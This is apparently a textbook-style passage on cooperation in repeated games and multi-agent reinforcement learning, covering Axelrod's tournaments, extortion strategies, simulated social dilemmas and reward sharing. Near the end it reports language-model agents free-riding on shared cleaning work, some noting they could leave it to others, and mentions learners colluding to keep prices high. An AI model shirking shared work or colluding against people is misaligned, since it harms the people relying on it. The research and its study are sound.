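A weakness of the theorem is that it allows so many outcomes. Permanent defection by both assistants is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ, and so are some very unequal arrangements. Suppose Ben's assistant books one table every week, while Ada's does so only every other week, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. Ada's assistant averages 3.5 a week and Ben's 1.5. Once δ is above about 0.77, neither can gain by departing from the pattern. Ben's assistant would prefer equal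 treatment but can't bring it about alone, and if it departs from the pattern, it will get only 1 a week once permanent defection begins.

The calculation shows whether cooperation can last, but it cannot predict whether agents will find it. Weis and colleagues note that agents that each optimise their own reward often end up in mutual defection. Mutual defection at δ = 0.9 does not show that the agents have failed to understand the game, because each may be making its best reply to the other.

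### Axelrod's tournaments

Since theory does not single out one strategy, Axelrod, a political scientist, asked experts to submit strategies as computer programs. The first contest, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), had 14 entries plus a program that chose at random. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times. A program's score was its average number of points per game. Constant mutual cooperation gives each program 600 points per game, and constant mutual defection gives each 200.

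Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with 504 points. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for a program that is never the first to defect, at least until the last couple of rounds. They scored between 472 and 504, while the best of the others scored 401.

Nice programs scored about 600 points against each other, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other programs. One of these, Downing, chose its moves by estimating how its partner responded to them. Its initial estimate was that the partner would not respond at all, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat punished these defections and then returned to cooperation as soon as Downing did, which was enough to shift Downing's estimates toward the view that cooperation would score higher. Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against Downing. Permanent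 retaliation, another entry, scored 207 against Downing and finished seventh in the tournament.

An even more forgiving program, tit-for-two-tats, would have won with a score of 532 if anyone had entered it. It retaliates only after two defections in a row.

Axelrod sent entrants to his second contest, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), a full analysis of the first. He received 62 programs from six countries, and tit-for-tat won again. This time players did not know the length of a game, which he drew at random from a distribution with δ = 0.99654. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats, which came only 24th. A program called Tester probed for soft opponents and could defect against tit-for-two-tats every other round without being punished. Tester itself came 46th because it lost too many points against opponents that retaliated.

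Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to the fact that it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives after one retaliation, and is simple enough for a partner to recognise. It can never score more than its partner in any one game, but it wins overall by scoring well with many partners, while more aggressive programs lower each other's scores.

### How much did the entrants matter?

The entries in Axelrod's second tournament suited tit-for-tat. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of all 63 programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Most of the others went to Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate tit-for-tat with rules for escaping cycles of retaliation, so different random numbers in 1980 could have produced a different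 winner. Programs cooperated in 75% of all moves. Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants knew tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and had designed their programs to cooperate with it.

They then added newer strategies from a library of 209. When they tried every combination of up to four, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. When they added all 209 at once, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, which came 16th. Automated training had produced 11 of the 15 strategies above it, and the leaders cooperated with each other while exploiting weaker opponents. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an earlier tournament of 176 strategies, which tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions.

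The tournament's format also affected which program won. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the scores from the first tournament by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five and sending each group's winner to a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, and two other nice programs won 30% and 25%. Each of those two scored 600 to tit-for-tat's 595 in their direct games, which is what a player gets against tit-for-tat by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Those five points could decide a final among cooperative programs. The new format rewarded programs for knowing when the game would end, an advantage that Axelrod had removed from his second contest.

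Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by games won, which put tit-for-tat last because it won none. This objection is weaker, because counting only wins makes the game zero-sum, and we shouldn't expect a cooperative strategy to do well in a zero-sum game. Their point about payoffs is more useful to an experimenter. They cite older experiments in which people's rate of cooperation ranged from 27% to 77% across seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

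Together, the reruns suggest that reciprocity does well when many others reciprocate, and that the best way to reciprocate depends on who else is playing.

### One mistaken move

All of these results assume that players do what they intend. Suppose both assistants use tit-for-tat and a software fault makes Ada's assistant book everything once. The next week, Ada's assistant copies Ben's cooperation, while Ben's copies the defection. The week after, they swap. The table shows this pattern and what happens with another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift. Ada's move is listed first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

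| Both players use | Week of the mistake | One week later | Two weeks later | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

The tit-for-tat players keep alternating until another mistake occurs, and each averages 2 points a round instead of 3. The second mistake is as likely to cause constant defection as to restore cooperation. Over a very long game, the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. Each player again averages 2 points, the same as if both had chosen moves by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer lengthens each phase but does not raise the average. Permanent retaliation does even worse, because a single mistake leaves both players earning 1 point a round from then on.

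Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If it forgives with probability 1/3, a mistake leads to two rounds of retaliation on average before cooperation resumes. If it forgives too often, other players can exploit it. In a long game, a player who deliberately defects once gains 1 point, then loses 3 points to retaliation with probability 1 − *g*, where *g* is the chance of forgiveness. Defection is unprofitable as long as 3(1 − *g*) is at least 1, so *g* can be as high as 2/3. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is 1/3.

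Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. After the mistake in the table, Ada's assistant has just earned 4 and keeps defecting, while Ben's has earned 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating. Martin Nowak, a biologist, and Karl Sigmund, a mathematician, proposed the strategy in 1993 as an improvement on tit-for-tat. Its weakness is that it keeps trying to cooperate with a partner that always defects, which earns it an average of only 0.5 per round.

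It also needs a higher δ to sustain cooperation. A deliberate defection gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, so δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − P). This threshold is 1/2 in the restaurant game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 1, but δ is always below 1 in a game that has a chance of ending.

Noise can change the result of a tournament, though not with every set of entrants. When Axelrod reran his first contest with a 1% chance that a player would misread the other's last move, tit-for-tat still won. Knight and colleagues reran his second contest with a 1% chance that a move would be flipped. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. They add that the comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would have protected their programs against errors if the rules had mentioned them.

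### Extortion

A generous player gives up something to keep cooperation going. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can also tilt the division of the gains in its own favour. They found a class of strategies, called zero-determinant after the mathematics of the proof, that look only at the previous round. In a long game, such a strategy forces a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the partner does. If *s*₁ is the score of the player using it and *s*₂ is the partner's, then

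α*s*₁ + β*s*₂ + γ = 0,

where the strategy determines the constants α, β and γ. Extortion is the special case

*s*₁ − P = χ(*s*₂ − P), with χ greater than 1.

The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is then always χ times its partner's gain.

A numerical case shows how this works without any determinants. Suppose Ada's assistant cooperates with probability 0.6 after Ben's has cooperated, and never after Ben's has defected. If Ben's cooperates in a share *q* of all rounds, Ada's cooperates in a share 0.6*q*. In the restaurant game, a player's average score equals 1, plus 3 times its partner's rate of cooperation, minus its own rate. So

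Ada's score = 1 + 3*q* − 0.6*q* = 1 + 2.4*q*,

Ben's score = 1 + 3(0.6*q*) − *q* = 1 + 0.8*q*.

Ada's gain is three times Ben's, so χ is 3. Ben's assistant does best by always cooperating, which raises its score from 1 to 1.8. Ada's assistant then scores 3.4, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Other strategies in the class have different effects. If Ada's assistant cooperates with probability 2/3 after cooperation and 1/3 after defection, Ben's assistant averages exactly 2 whatever it does. Tit-for-tat also belongs to the class, and it forces the two scores to be equal. The method is not limited to the prisoner's dilemma, and *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) constructs such strategies for four different games.

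Whether extortion works depends on the partner. A partner that only adjusts its play towards higher scores will drift into full cooperation, which is why extortion reappears in research on agents that learn from each other. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) follows Press and Dyson in comparing the game to an ultimatum when the partner understands that it is being extorted. If Ben's assistant refuses to cooperate until it gets better terms, it loses 0.8 points a round, but Ada's loses 2.4.

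Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that in the only earlier published test, people cooperated half as often with extortioners as with generous players, so generosity earned more. The paper itself found the opposite, and suggests that the earlier subjects may have had too little opportunity to learn.

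If both assistants use the extortion strategy above, each cooperates 0.6 times as often as the other. In the long run this is possible only if neither cooperates, so both end up with 1. Extortion also earns 1 against tit-for-tat, while two tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other if nobody makes mistakes. An extortioner can therefore outscore or equal every partner and still do badly overall. When Knight and colleagues added a set of zero-determinant strategies to Axelrod's second field, they were scattered through the ranking, and a generous one came first.

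### When successful strategies spread

So far each player has kept its strategy. In practice, developers and users may drop agents that earn little and copy those that earn more. The replicator equation models this for a large population:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population using strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ is that strategy's average payoff against the current population, and *f̄* is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less.

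Take a population of 10% tit-for-tat players and 90% permanent defectors, who meet at random and play the restaurant game with δ = 0.9. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each per game, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the types meet, tit-for-tat loses the first round and earns 9, while the defector earns 13. The averages are

tit-for-tat: 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 9 = 11.1,

defectors: 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.3,

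everyone: 0.1 × 11.1 + 0.9 × 10.3 = 10.38.

So tit-for-tat's share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (11.1 − 10.38) = 0.072. To calculate shares one generation at a time, Axelrod made each strategy's new share proportional to its old share times its score. Tit-for-tat then rises from 10% to 0.1 × 11.1/10.38, or about 10.7%. Adding the same amount to every payoff makes this step smaller without changing the players' incentives, so the speed of such a simulation means little by itself.

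Tit-for-tat spreads in this population only if its share is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. A smaller group can still spread if its members meet each other more often than they would by chance. Axelrod calculated that when such a group is a negligible part of the population, its members need to play about 5% of their games with each other.

He also ran the process on all the entries to his second tournament. One program, Harrington, increased its share for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those programs disappeared, its score fell, and by the thousandth generation it had died out too. Tit-for-tat was then the most common strategy and was still growing fastest. Tewolde and colleagues apply the same kind of dynamics to the scores of language models.

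The equation only changes the shares of strategies already present, and it ignores chance. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a player that always cooperates earns just as much as the rest, so unconditional cooperators can become more common through random drift. If there are enough of them, a newly introduced defector will do well by exploiting them. Chance can also help cooperation. In a population of defectors, an extortioner earns the same as a defector, and *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) describes how such drift can undermine a population that always defects. Once extortioners are common, unconditional cooperators can spread among them, because a cooperator earns 1.8 from an extortioner, while extortioners earn only 1 from each other.

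### What to calculate before an experiment

A researcher can work out most of the relevant numbers from the payoff table, before training or prompting any agents.

| Quantity | Calculation | Restaurant game |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ for permanent retaliation | (T − R)/(T − P) | 1/3 |
| Lowest δ for tit-for-tat | the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) | 1/3 |
| Lowest δ for win-stay, lose-shift | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1/2 |
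| Average number of rounds | 1/(1 − δ) | 10 if δ = 0.9 |
| Expected mistakes per game | 2 × error rate per move × number of rounds | 4 in 200 rounds with 1% errors |
| Score per round from random play | (T + R + P + S)/4 | 2 |
| Share that tit-for-tat needs to spread among defectors | set the two average payoffs equal and solve for the share | 1/18 if δ = 0.9 |
| Division of the gains | (own score − P)/(partner's score − P) | 1 if equal, 3 for the extortioner above |

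The researcher should also find out whether the agents can tell which round is the last, whether from the instructions, a round counter or long experience of games of the same length. If the experiment will rank several strategies, it helps to tabulate what each earns against every other and against itself, then recompute the ranking with each strategy left out in turn. If removing one weak strategy changes the winner, the result depends more on which strategies were entered than on the merits of the winner. All of these calculations assume that the same two agents keep meeting, because if partners change, an agent can be punished only if its reputation follows it.

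## Building a simulated world in place of a payoff table

In the restaurant game, an assistant defects by making a single choice. A real assistant would have to contact the restaurants one after another while the other assistant did the same. Leibo and colleagues list five features of real dilemmas that payoff tables omit, and this example has all of them:

- Choices extend over time. Booking every table in town takes many requests.
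- Cooperation and defection are properties of policies. A second booking could be the start of a grab or could replace a table that fell through, and only the wider pattern shows which.
- Cooperation comes in degrees. Holding two tables does less harm than holding twenty.
- Moves are only roughly simultaneous. Ben's assistant may notice tables disappearing and react before Ada's has finished.
- Information is partial. Neither assistant can see who holds the missing tables.

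They instead built a small simulated world, let agents learn to act in it, and then worked out which game the agents were playing.

### From a world to a payoff table

Such a world is a Markov game. At each step it is in some state, and each player observes part of that state and chooses an action. The actions together determine each player's reward and the odds of each possible next state. A player's payoff is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

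*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ weights future rewards, as δ does in a repeated game. Leibo and colleagues usually set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A payoff table is a Markov game with only one state.

A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one labelled cooperation and the other defection. The payoffs when policies from these sets play each other must meet the four conditions for a social dilemma.

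1. Train agents under different conditions, such as plentiful and scarce food, so that they learn different policies.
2. Pick a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and two cut-offs. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperation and those above the upper one as defection. Policies in between count as neither.
3. Play cooperators against cooperators, cooperators against defectors, and defectors against defectors, over many episodes.
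4. Average each side's return, which is its total reward in an episode. The averages are estimates of R, S, T and P.
5. Check the estimates against the four conditions.

The table that results is an empirical payoff matrix. It treats the choice of a whole policy as if it were a single move.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tried this in two grid worlds, in each of which two agents move around for 1,000 steps per episode. The agents were independent learners, meaning each learned from its own reward and treated the other as part of its environment. Each used a small neural network (a deep Q-network) to estimate the future reward from every available action. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one.

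In Gathering, an agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set time. Agents can also fire a beam that removes the other agent from the game for a while after two hits. This earns the shooter no points directly but leaves it all the apples. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents were highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or a removed agent stayed out for a long time, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or removal was brief.

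In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance (the capture radius) gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger reward reflects the risk that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. The measure of cooperation was the average number of wolves present at a capture, which rose with the size of the group reward and with the capture radius. The wolves found two ways to cooperate. Some met up before hunting together, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

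To estimate the payoffs, Leibo and colleagues labelled policies by the settings they were trained in. In Gathering, policies from the rich, low-conflict settings counted as cooperation and those from the poor, high-conflict settings as defection. Most of the Gathering settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, which involve both greed and fear. Greed arises because an aggressive agent gains from removing a peaceful one. Fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents each get some by taking turns removing each other. Wolfpack produced all three standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

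### When the same table hides different problems

When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, which can learn more complex policies, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. A researcher who kept only the payoff tables could have expected similar behaviour in both worlds, because both can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma.

Their explanation is that defection was harder to learn in one world and cooperation was harder in the other. An agent in Gathering can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but to defect it has to track and aim at a moving target. A wolf can ignore its partner when hunting alone, but has to coordinate with it to hunt as a pair. In each world, the larger network made the harder skill easier to learn. No change to T, R, P or S could represent this, because using a payoff table means assuming that players can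 already carry out either choice perfectly.

The explanation came after the result, and the comparison covers only two worlds and two network sizes. Still, the reversal is a counterexample to any general claim that more capable learners cooperate more, or that they cooperate less. The effect of extra capacity depends on which skill it helps with. Ada and Ben's assistants seem closer to the wolves, since booking every table takes only a simple loop, while sharing them out takes coordination.

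Other changes had the same effect in both worlds. Agents defected less when they learned from a larger store of past experience. They defected more when γ was higher, the opposite of what we would expect from the thresholds for repeated games. In Gathering, the likely reason is that the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, so a patient agent values it more. The threat of later punishment could not restrain these agents, since they acted only on what they could currently see. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that in their worlds, too, a policy without memory cannot reward a partner for earlier cooperation, because the current picture does not show what the partner did.

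### Coin Game, Cleanup and Harvest

Later researchers settled on a few standard worlds. In the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced, two players move around a small board on which coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some pairs on their own rewards, and these agents learned to take every coin. Pairs trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to take only coins of their own colour. Scores from 1,000 games per pairing imply the following payoffs.

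| | Partner takes only its own colour | Partner takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes only its own colour** | R = 68 | S = −56 |
| **Takes every coin** | T = 109 | P = 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with a greed of 41 and a fear of 58. We can also work out the defector's skill from the table. Two cooperators collect 68 coins each. If a lone defector takes a share *f* of its partner's coins as well as all its own, it gets 68 + 68*f*, while the partner gets 68(1 − *f*) − 136*f*. Both measured payoffs fit an *f* of about 0.6, so the defector reached about three in five of its partner's coins first. A slower defector would have produced a smaller T under the same rules. *JaxMARL* (2023), a library that includes the game, gives an expected payoff of 0 for two players who ignore colour, close to the measured 2.

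Cleanup is a public goods game for a larger group. Agents get 1 point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Pollution keeps building up, and an agent can't eat apples while it is cleaning the river. Everyone benefits from the cleaning, including agents that never leave the orchard.

Harvest is a commons dilemma. Agents again get 1 point per apple, and an eaten apple is more likely to grow back if other apples remain nearby. In a recent version, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.025 with at least three apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. Regrowth therefore takes an average of 40 steps with at least three apples nearby and 1,000 steps with only one. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains 1 point and ends the patch's growth for everyone.

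Cleanup and Harvest became the usual environments for testing changes to agents' rewards. In both, a selfish act can cause harm much later and to agents that were nowhere near it, a problem the Coin Game mostly lacks.

### Checking the dilemma in SocialJax

A simulated world where agents harvest shared apples may not be a social dilemma, because the apples might regrow so fast that restraint is unnecessary, or so slowly that it doesn't help. In *SocialJax*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built nine worlds and drew a Schelling diagram for each. They trained cooperators on a reward shared by the whole group and defectors on individual rewards, then averaged returns over 30 episodes for different mixtures of the two.

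| World | What cooperating involves | Main reason to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | taking only one's own colour | fear |
| Harvest (three layouts) | leaving enough apples to regrow | fear |
| Cleanup | cleaning the river | greed |
| Coop Mining | mining gold with others instead of iron alone | greed |
| Mushrooms | eating mushrooms that feed the others | fear |
| Gift Refinement | giving away tokens, which triples them | fear |
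| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | collecting "cooperate" tokens before meeting others | greed |

The diagrams also show how many defectors each world can tolerate. In the open version of Harvest, a single defector severely reduces everyone else's returns because it eats the last apple in patch after patch. In another version, the apples are in two rooms, and a lone defector that has emptied one has to find its way into the other, so it takes more than one defector to do the same damage. In Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three of the seven agents clean, and once enough do, an agent gains by leaving the work to the rest.

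Guo and colleagues separately match their worlds to classic games, and some of the matches disagree with the diagrams. They list Coop Mining as a stag hunt, in which players should defect out of fear, but they measured mainly greed, because the cooperators neglected the iron and left more of it for a defector. They list Mushrooms as chicken, in which players should defect out of greed, but they measured fear. An exact match is unlikely because the classic games have two players and these worlds have at least five. Even so, the diagram is a better guide than the story for a researcher choosing a world to study fear or greed.

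SocialJax also makes experiments much faster. It runs on graphics processors and can simulate thousands of copies of a world at once. Guo and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps in the Coin Game within three hours. They estimated that the same training in Melting Pot, an older suite, would take about 150 or 1,300 hours, depending on the software. Melting Pot gives agents images instead of a grid of numbers, so the tasks were not quite the same. Faster runs make it practical for a researcher to repeat an experiment and to check whether each setting contains a dilemma.

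### Where the labels can mislead

All these results depend on what the experimenter counts as defection. Any number of shots chosen as the point where an agent in Gathering becomes a defector is somewhat arbitrary, and moving the cut-offs changes which policies are included in the average payoffs. If mild defectors are included, T may fall below R, and agents then no longer have greed as a motive to defect. A careful report would show that the type of game stays the same over a range of cut-offs.

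In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid setting cut-offs by hand. They let untrained agents wander around a 3-by-3 Coin Game and recorded the moments before each reward. A neural network learned to predict from these records who would be rewarded and what colour the coin was. An algorithm then sorted the network's internal representations into two clusters, which the researchers used to train one cooperative and one selfish policy. This method removes the cut-off, but the experimenters still decided that there should be two clusters and told the network that colour mattered. Choosing what to tell the network would be difficult in a world whose designers do not already know what separates cooperation from defection.

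Training on a shared reward, as in SocialJax, also avoids cut-offs, but it labels policies by their training objective, which an agent can fail to achieve. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) points out that players in the Coin Game can pursue selfish or prosocial goals, efficiently or inefficiently. A low score may therefore mean that an agent is selfish or clumsy.

An agent can also look more cooperative than it is. A small network in Gathering may be peaceful only because it never learned to aim. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem with their measure for Harvest, the number of apples left on the map. An agent that eats nothing gets an excellent score, and some agents trained to be altruistic left so many apples for others that the group's total return fell.

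Lack of skill may even explain a conflict between two of the results above. SocialJax found no greed in the Coin Game when the partner cooperates, while Lerer and Peysakhovich's payoffs show a gain of 41 from defecting. The rules are essentially the same, and they seem to guarantee some greed, since an agent gains a point by picking up a cooperative partner's coin instead of passing it. The defectors in SocialJax had trained alongside other defectors, so they may simply have been poor at exploiting a cooperator. A Schelling diagram compares only the policies that the researcher trained, so it can miss a better defector. Researchers can check for one by holding the partner's policy fixed and training a new agent against it. When Lerer and Peysakhovich did this with a cooperative partner, the new agent learned to exploit it.

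Agents can misjudge each other in the same way. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a strategy that retaliated permanently once its partner made any move other than the one it considered cooperative. Two copies averaged only 2 points each, no better than two defectors, although both began by cooperating. Many routes to a coin are harmless, but each copy treated the other's route as defection. A second strategy used simulations to estimate how much the partner had gained by each move, and retaliated only when the total gain exceeded a set amount. Two copies of this strategy averaged 63, close to the 68 of full cooperation. Measuring defection by its effect on payoffs also makes sense for researchers, though they still need to choose a threshold.

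*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how several measures together can separate skill from motive. Teams of five copies of a language model played five trials of a version of Cleanup with unfamiliar tools, all in the same world. The effective number of cleaners is 1/Σ*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the cleaning. It is 5 if all five agents do equal work and 1 if one agent does everything. For seven of the eight models, this number tended to fall from trial to trial.

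Having fewer cleaners could mean free-riding or a sensible division of labour, so the researchers also looked at the total amount of cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both cleaning and returns high, which fits specialisation. Teams of GPT-6 Sol and three other models cleaned less and earned less, which fits free-riding, and some agents had written in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others. For the eighth model, the small Qwen3.5-4B, the number of cleaners rose, which the researchers attribute to agents being slow to learn how the tools worked rather than to growing cooperation. They tested each model in only three worlds, so the differences between models are less well established than the method.

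The remaining weakness is that these worlds are small. SocialJax agents see a window of 11 by 11 squares and choose from a short list of moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coin Game does not have all five features on Leibo and colleagues' list, because both players can see the whole board, as *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) notes. Most of these worlds also have fixed rules, so agents can spend millions of steps adapting to one particular world. *OpenSocialJax* varies the map and hides the rules, and its version of Cleanup has more than 57 million possible sets of tool recipes. But its agents cannot talk to each other, offer deals or sign contracts.

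Leibo and colleagues argued that a simpler model is preferable unless a more realistic one leads to different conclusions. The reversal between Gathering and Wolfpack was their evidence that it can. The same standard applies to expanding the simulated worlds. A bigger map with more apples would add little, but a world in which assistants could see a booking system, message each other and cancel at the last minute might change which skill is hardest to learn.

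## Training agents on their own reward or a shared one

In the Coin Game, agents defected when trained on their own rewards and cooperated when trained on the sum of both players' rewards. A researcher needs only a payoff table to explain this difference and to calculate how much weight an agent must give to its partner's payoff before cooperation becomes its best choice.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

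Suppose Ada's assistant books one table with probability *p*, and Ben's does so with probability *q*. Many learning algorithms follow a gradient, which means they estimate how the average reward would change if the agent took an action slightly more often, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the reward. If Ada's assistant cooperates more often, it gets R instead of T when Ben's cooperates, and S instead of P when Ben's defects. Its average payoff therefore changes at a rate of

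*q*(R − T) + (1 − *q*)(S − P).

In the restaurant game, R − T and S − P are both −1, so the rate is −1 for every *q*. Ada's assistant always gains by cooperating less, and so does Ben's.

If both assistants start with a ½ probability of cooperating and each update lowers it by 0.1, they reach constant defection after five updates. With each update, an assistant gains 0.1 points from its own change but loses 0.3 from its partner's, so its average payoff falls from 2 to 1 over the five updates. An independent learner ignores the loss from its partner's change, so it keeps lowering its own probability of cooperating.

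With the earlier stag hunt payoffs, the same expression is 2*q* − 1, so two learners that start on the same side of ½ move the same way as the population in that example. In chicken it is 1 − 2*q*, so any two learners that start at different values move further apart until one always swerves and the other never does. The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the three games in which every starting point leads to mutual defection.

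### When self-interested learners reach cooperation

The calculation above assumes that an agent's choice has no effect on its partner's next one. In a repeated game it can have an effect, as long as the agents remember what happened. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this case when most research on reinforcement learning still involved a single agent or agents whose interests fully agreed. They used Q-learning, the method on which the deep Q-networks in Gathering and Wolfpack build, and they defined the agent's situation by both players' previous moves. After every move, the agent updates its estimate for the action it took in that situation:

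new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate).

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later proved that such learners can learn to cooperate. Their agents remember one round, so a table of eight estimates covers two actions in each of four situations. The proof assumes self-play, in which one table chooses both players' moves. Three policies are then stable: constant defection, permanent retaliation, and win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), the same threshold of 1/2 that applies to δ in the restaurant game.

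The policy the learners reach depends on their initial estimates. With γ at 0.9, mutual defection forever is worth 10 points in the restaurant game and mutual cooperation forever 30. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth about 19.5. Suppose defection initially has the higher estimate in the table for every situation, and the players have just defected. The learning then goes through three stages.

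1. Both players keep defecting, which pulls the estimate for defecting after mutual defection down towards 10. The estimate for cooperating there, say 15, does not change because nobody has tried it. Once the estimate for defecting falls below 15, both players switch to cooperation.
2. The table still favours defection after mutual cooperation, so the players alternate. This pulls the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation down towards 19.5. Once it falls below the untested estimate for cooperating, say 22, the players also start cooperating after mutual cooperation.
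3. They now cooperate in every round, which pulls the estimate for cooperation up towards 30, so they have no reason to switch back.

The players still defect after a round in which only one of them cooperated, so they have learned win-stay, lose-shift. To learn this strategy, they must start with an estimate for cooperating that is between 10 and 19.5 after mutual defection, and between 19.5 and 30 after mutual cooperation. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must also start above the one for defecting after mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call such estimates optimistic because the agent has to expect more from cooperating than it has received from defecting. An agent whose estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started below 10 would never try cooperating.

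If the agents sometimes move at random, the proven result still holds with high probability when those moves are rare and the step size is small, though the agents may end up alternating as in the second stage. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, cooperation disappeared when agents moved at random 20% of the time. Bertrand and colleagues also found that a neural-network version learned win-stay, lose-shift after initial practice against a random partner.

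Self-play matters here because it makes both players switch in the same round. If Ada's assistant had its own table and switched first, it would get 0 for its first attempt, and its optimistic estimate would fall. Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the major limitation of their analysis, although they cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time. Self-interested learning can lead to cooperation, but developers can't rely on it. Such cooperation isn't always welcome either, since the same process could teach pricing programs to keep prices high.

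### Giving weight to the partner's payoff

A more direct remedy is to change the agents' rewards. Suppose each assistant's reward is its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's. Ada's assistant then receives the following rewards.

| | Ben's books one table | Ben's books everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's books one table** | 3 + 3*w* | 4*w* |
| **Ada's books everything** | 4 | 1 + *w* |

If Ben's assistant cooperates, the other assistant does at least as well by cooperating when 3 + 3*w* ≥ 4, so *w* must be at least 1/3. If Ben's assistant defects, the condition is 4*w* ≥ 1 + *w*, which also gives 1/3. At exactly 1/3 the other assistant is indifferent, and above that cooperation is its dominant action. In the gradient, the rate is now 3*w* − 1, because cooperating lowers an assistant's own reward by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3.

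For other payoffs, *w* must be at least (T − R)/(R − S) to remove greed and at least (P − S)/(T − P) to remove fear. With the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4. At *w* = 1/2, the agents would be playing chicken, because each would want to cooperate with a defector but still exploit a cooperator.

Psychologists describe people's preferences in similar terms. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists a competitive orientation, which means maximising how far one's own outcome exceeds others' (*w* = −1), and a prosocial one, which means maximising the total (*w* = 1). An altruistic agent values only others' outcomes.

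A shared reward, with *w* at 1, works less well in large groups. Hughes and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for the group's total is rewarded even for apples it had nothing to do with, and that this problem grows with the number of agents. Some agents may then stop contributing. A shared reward also requires access to every agent's reward, which may be private, and it can make agents depend too much on the partners they trained with.

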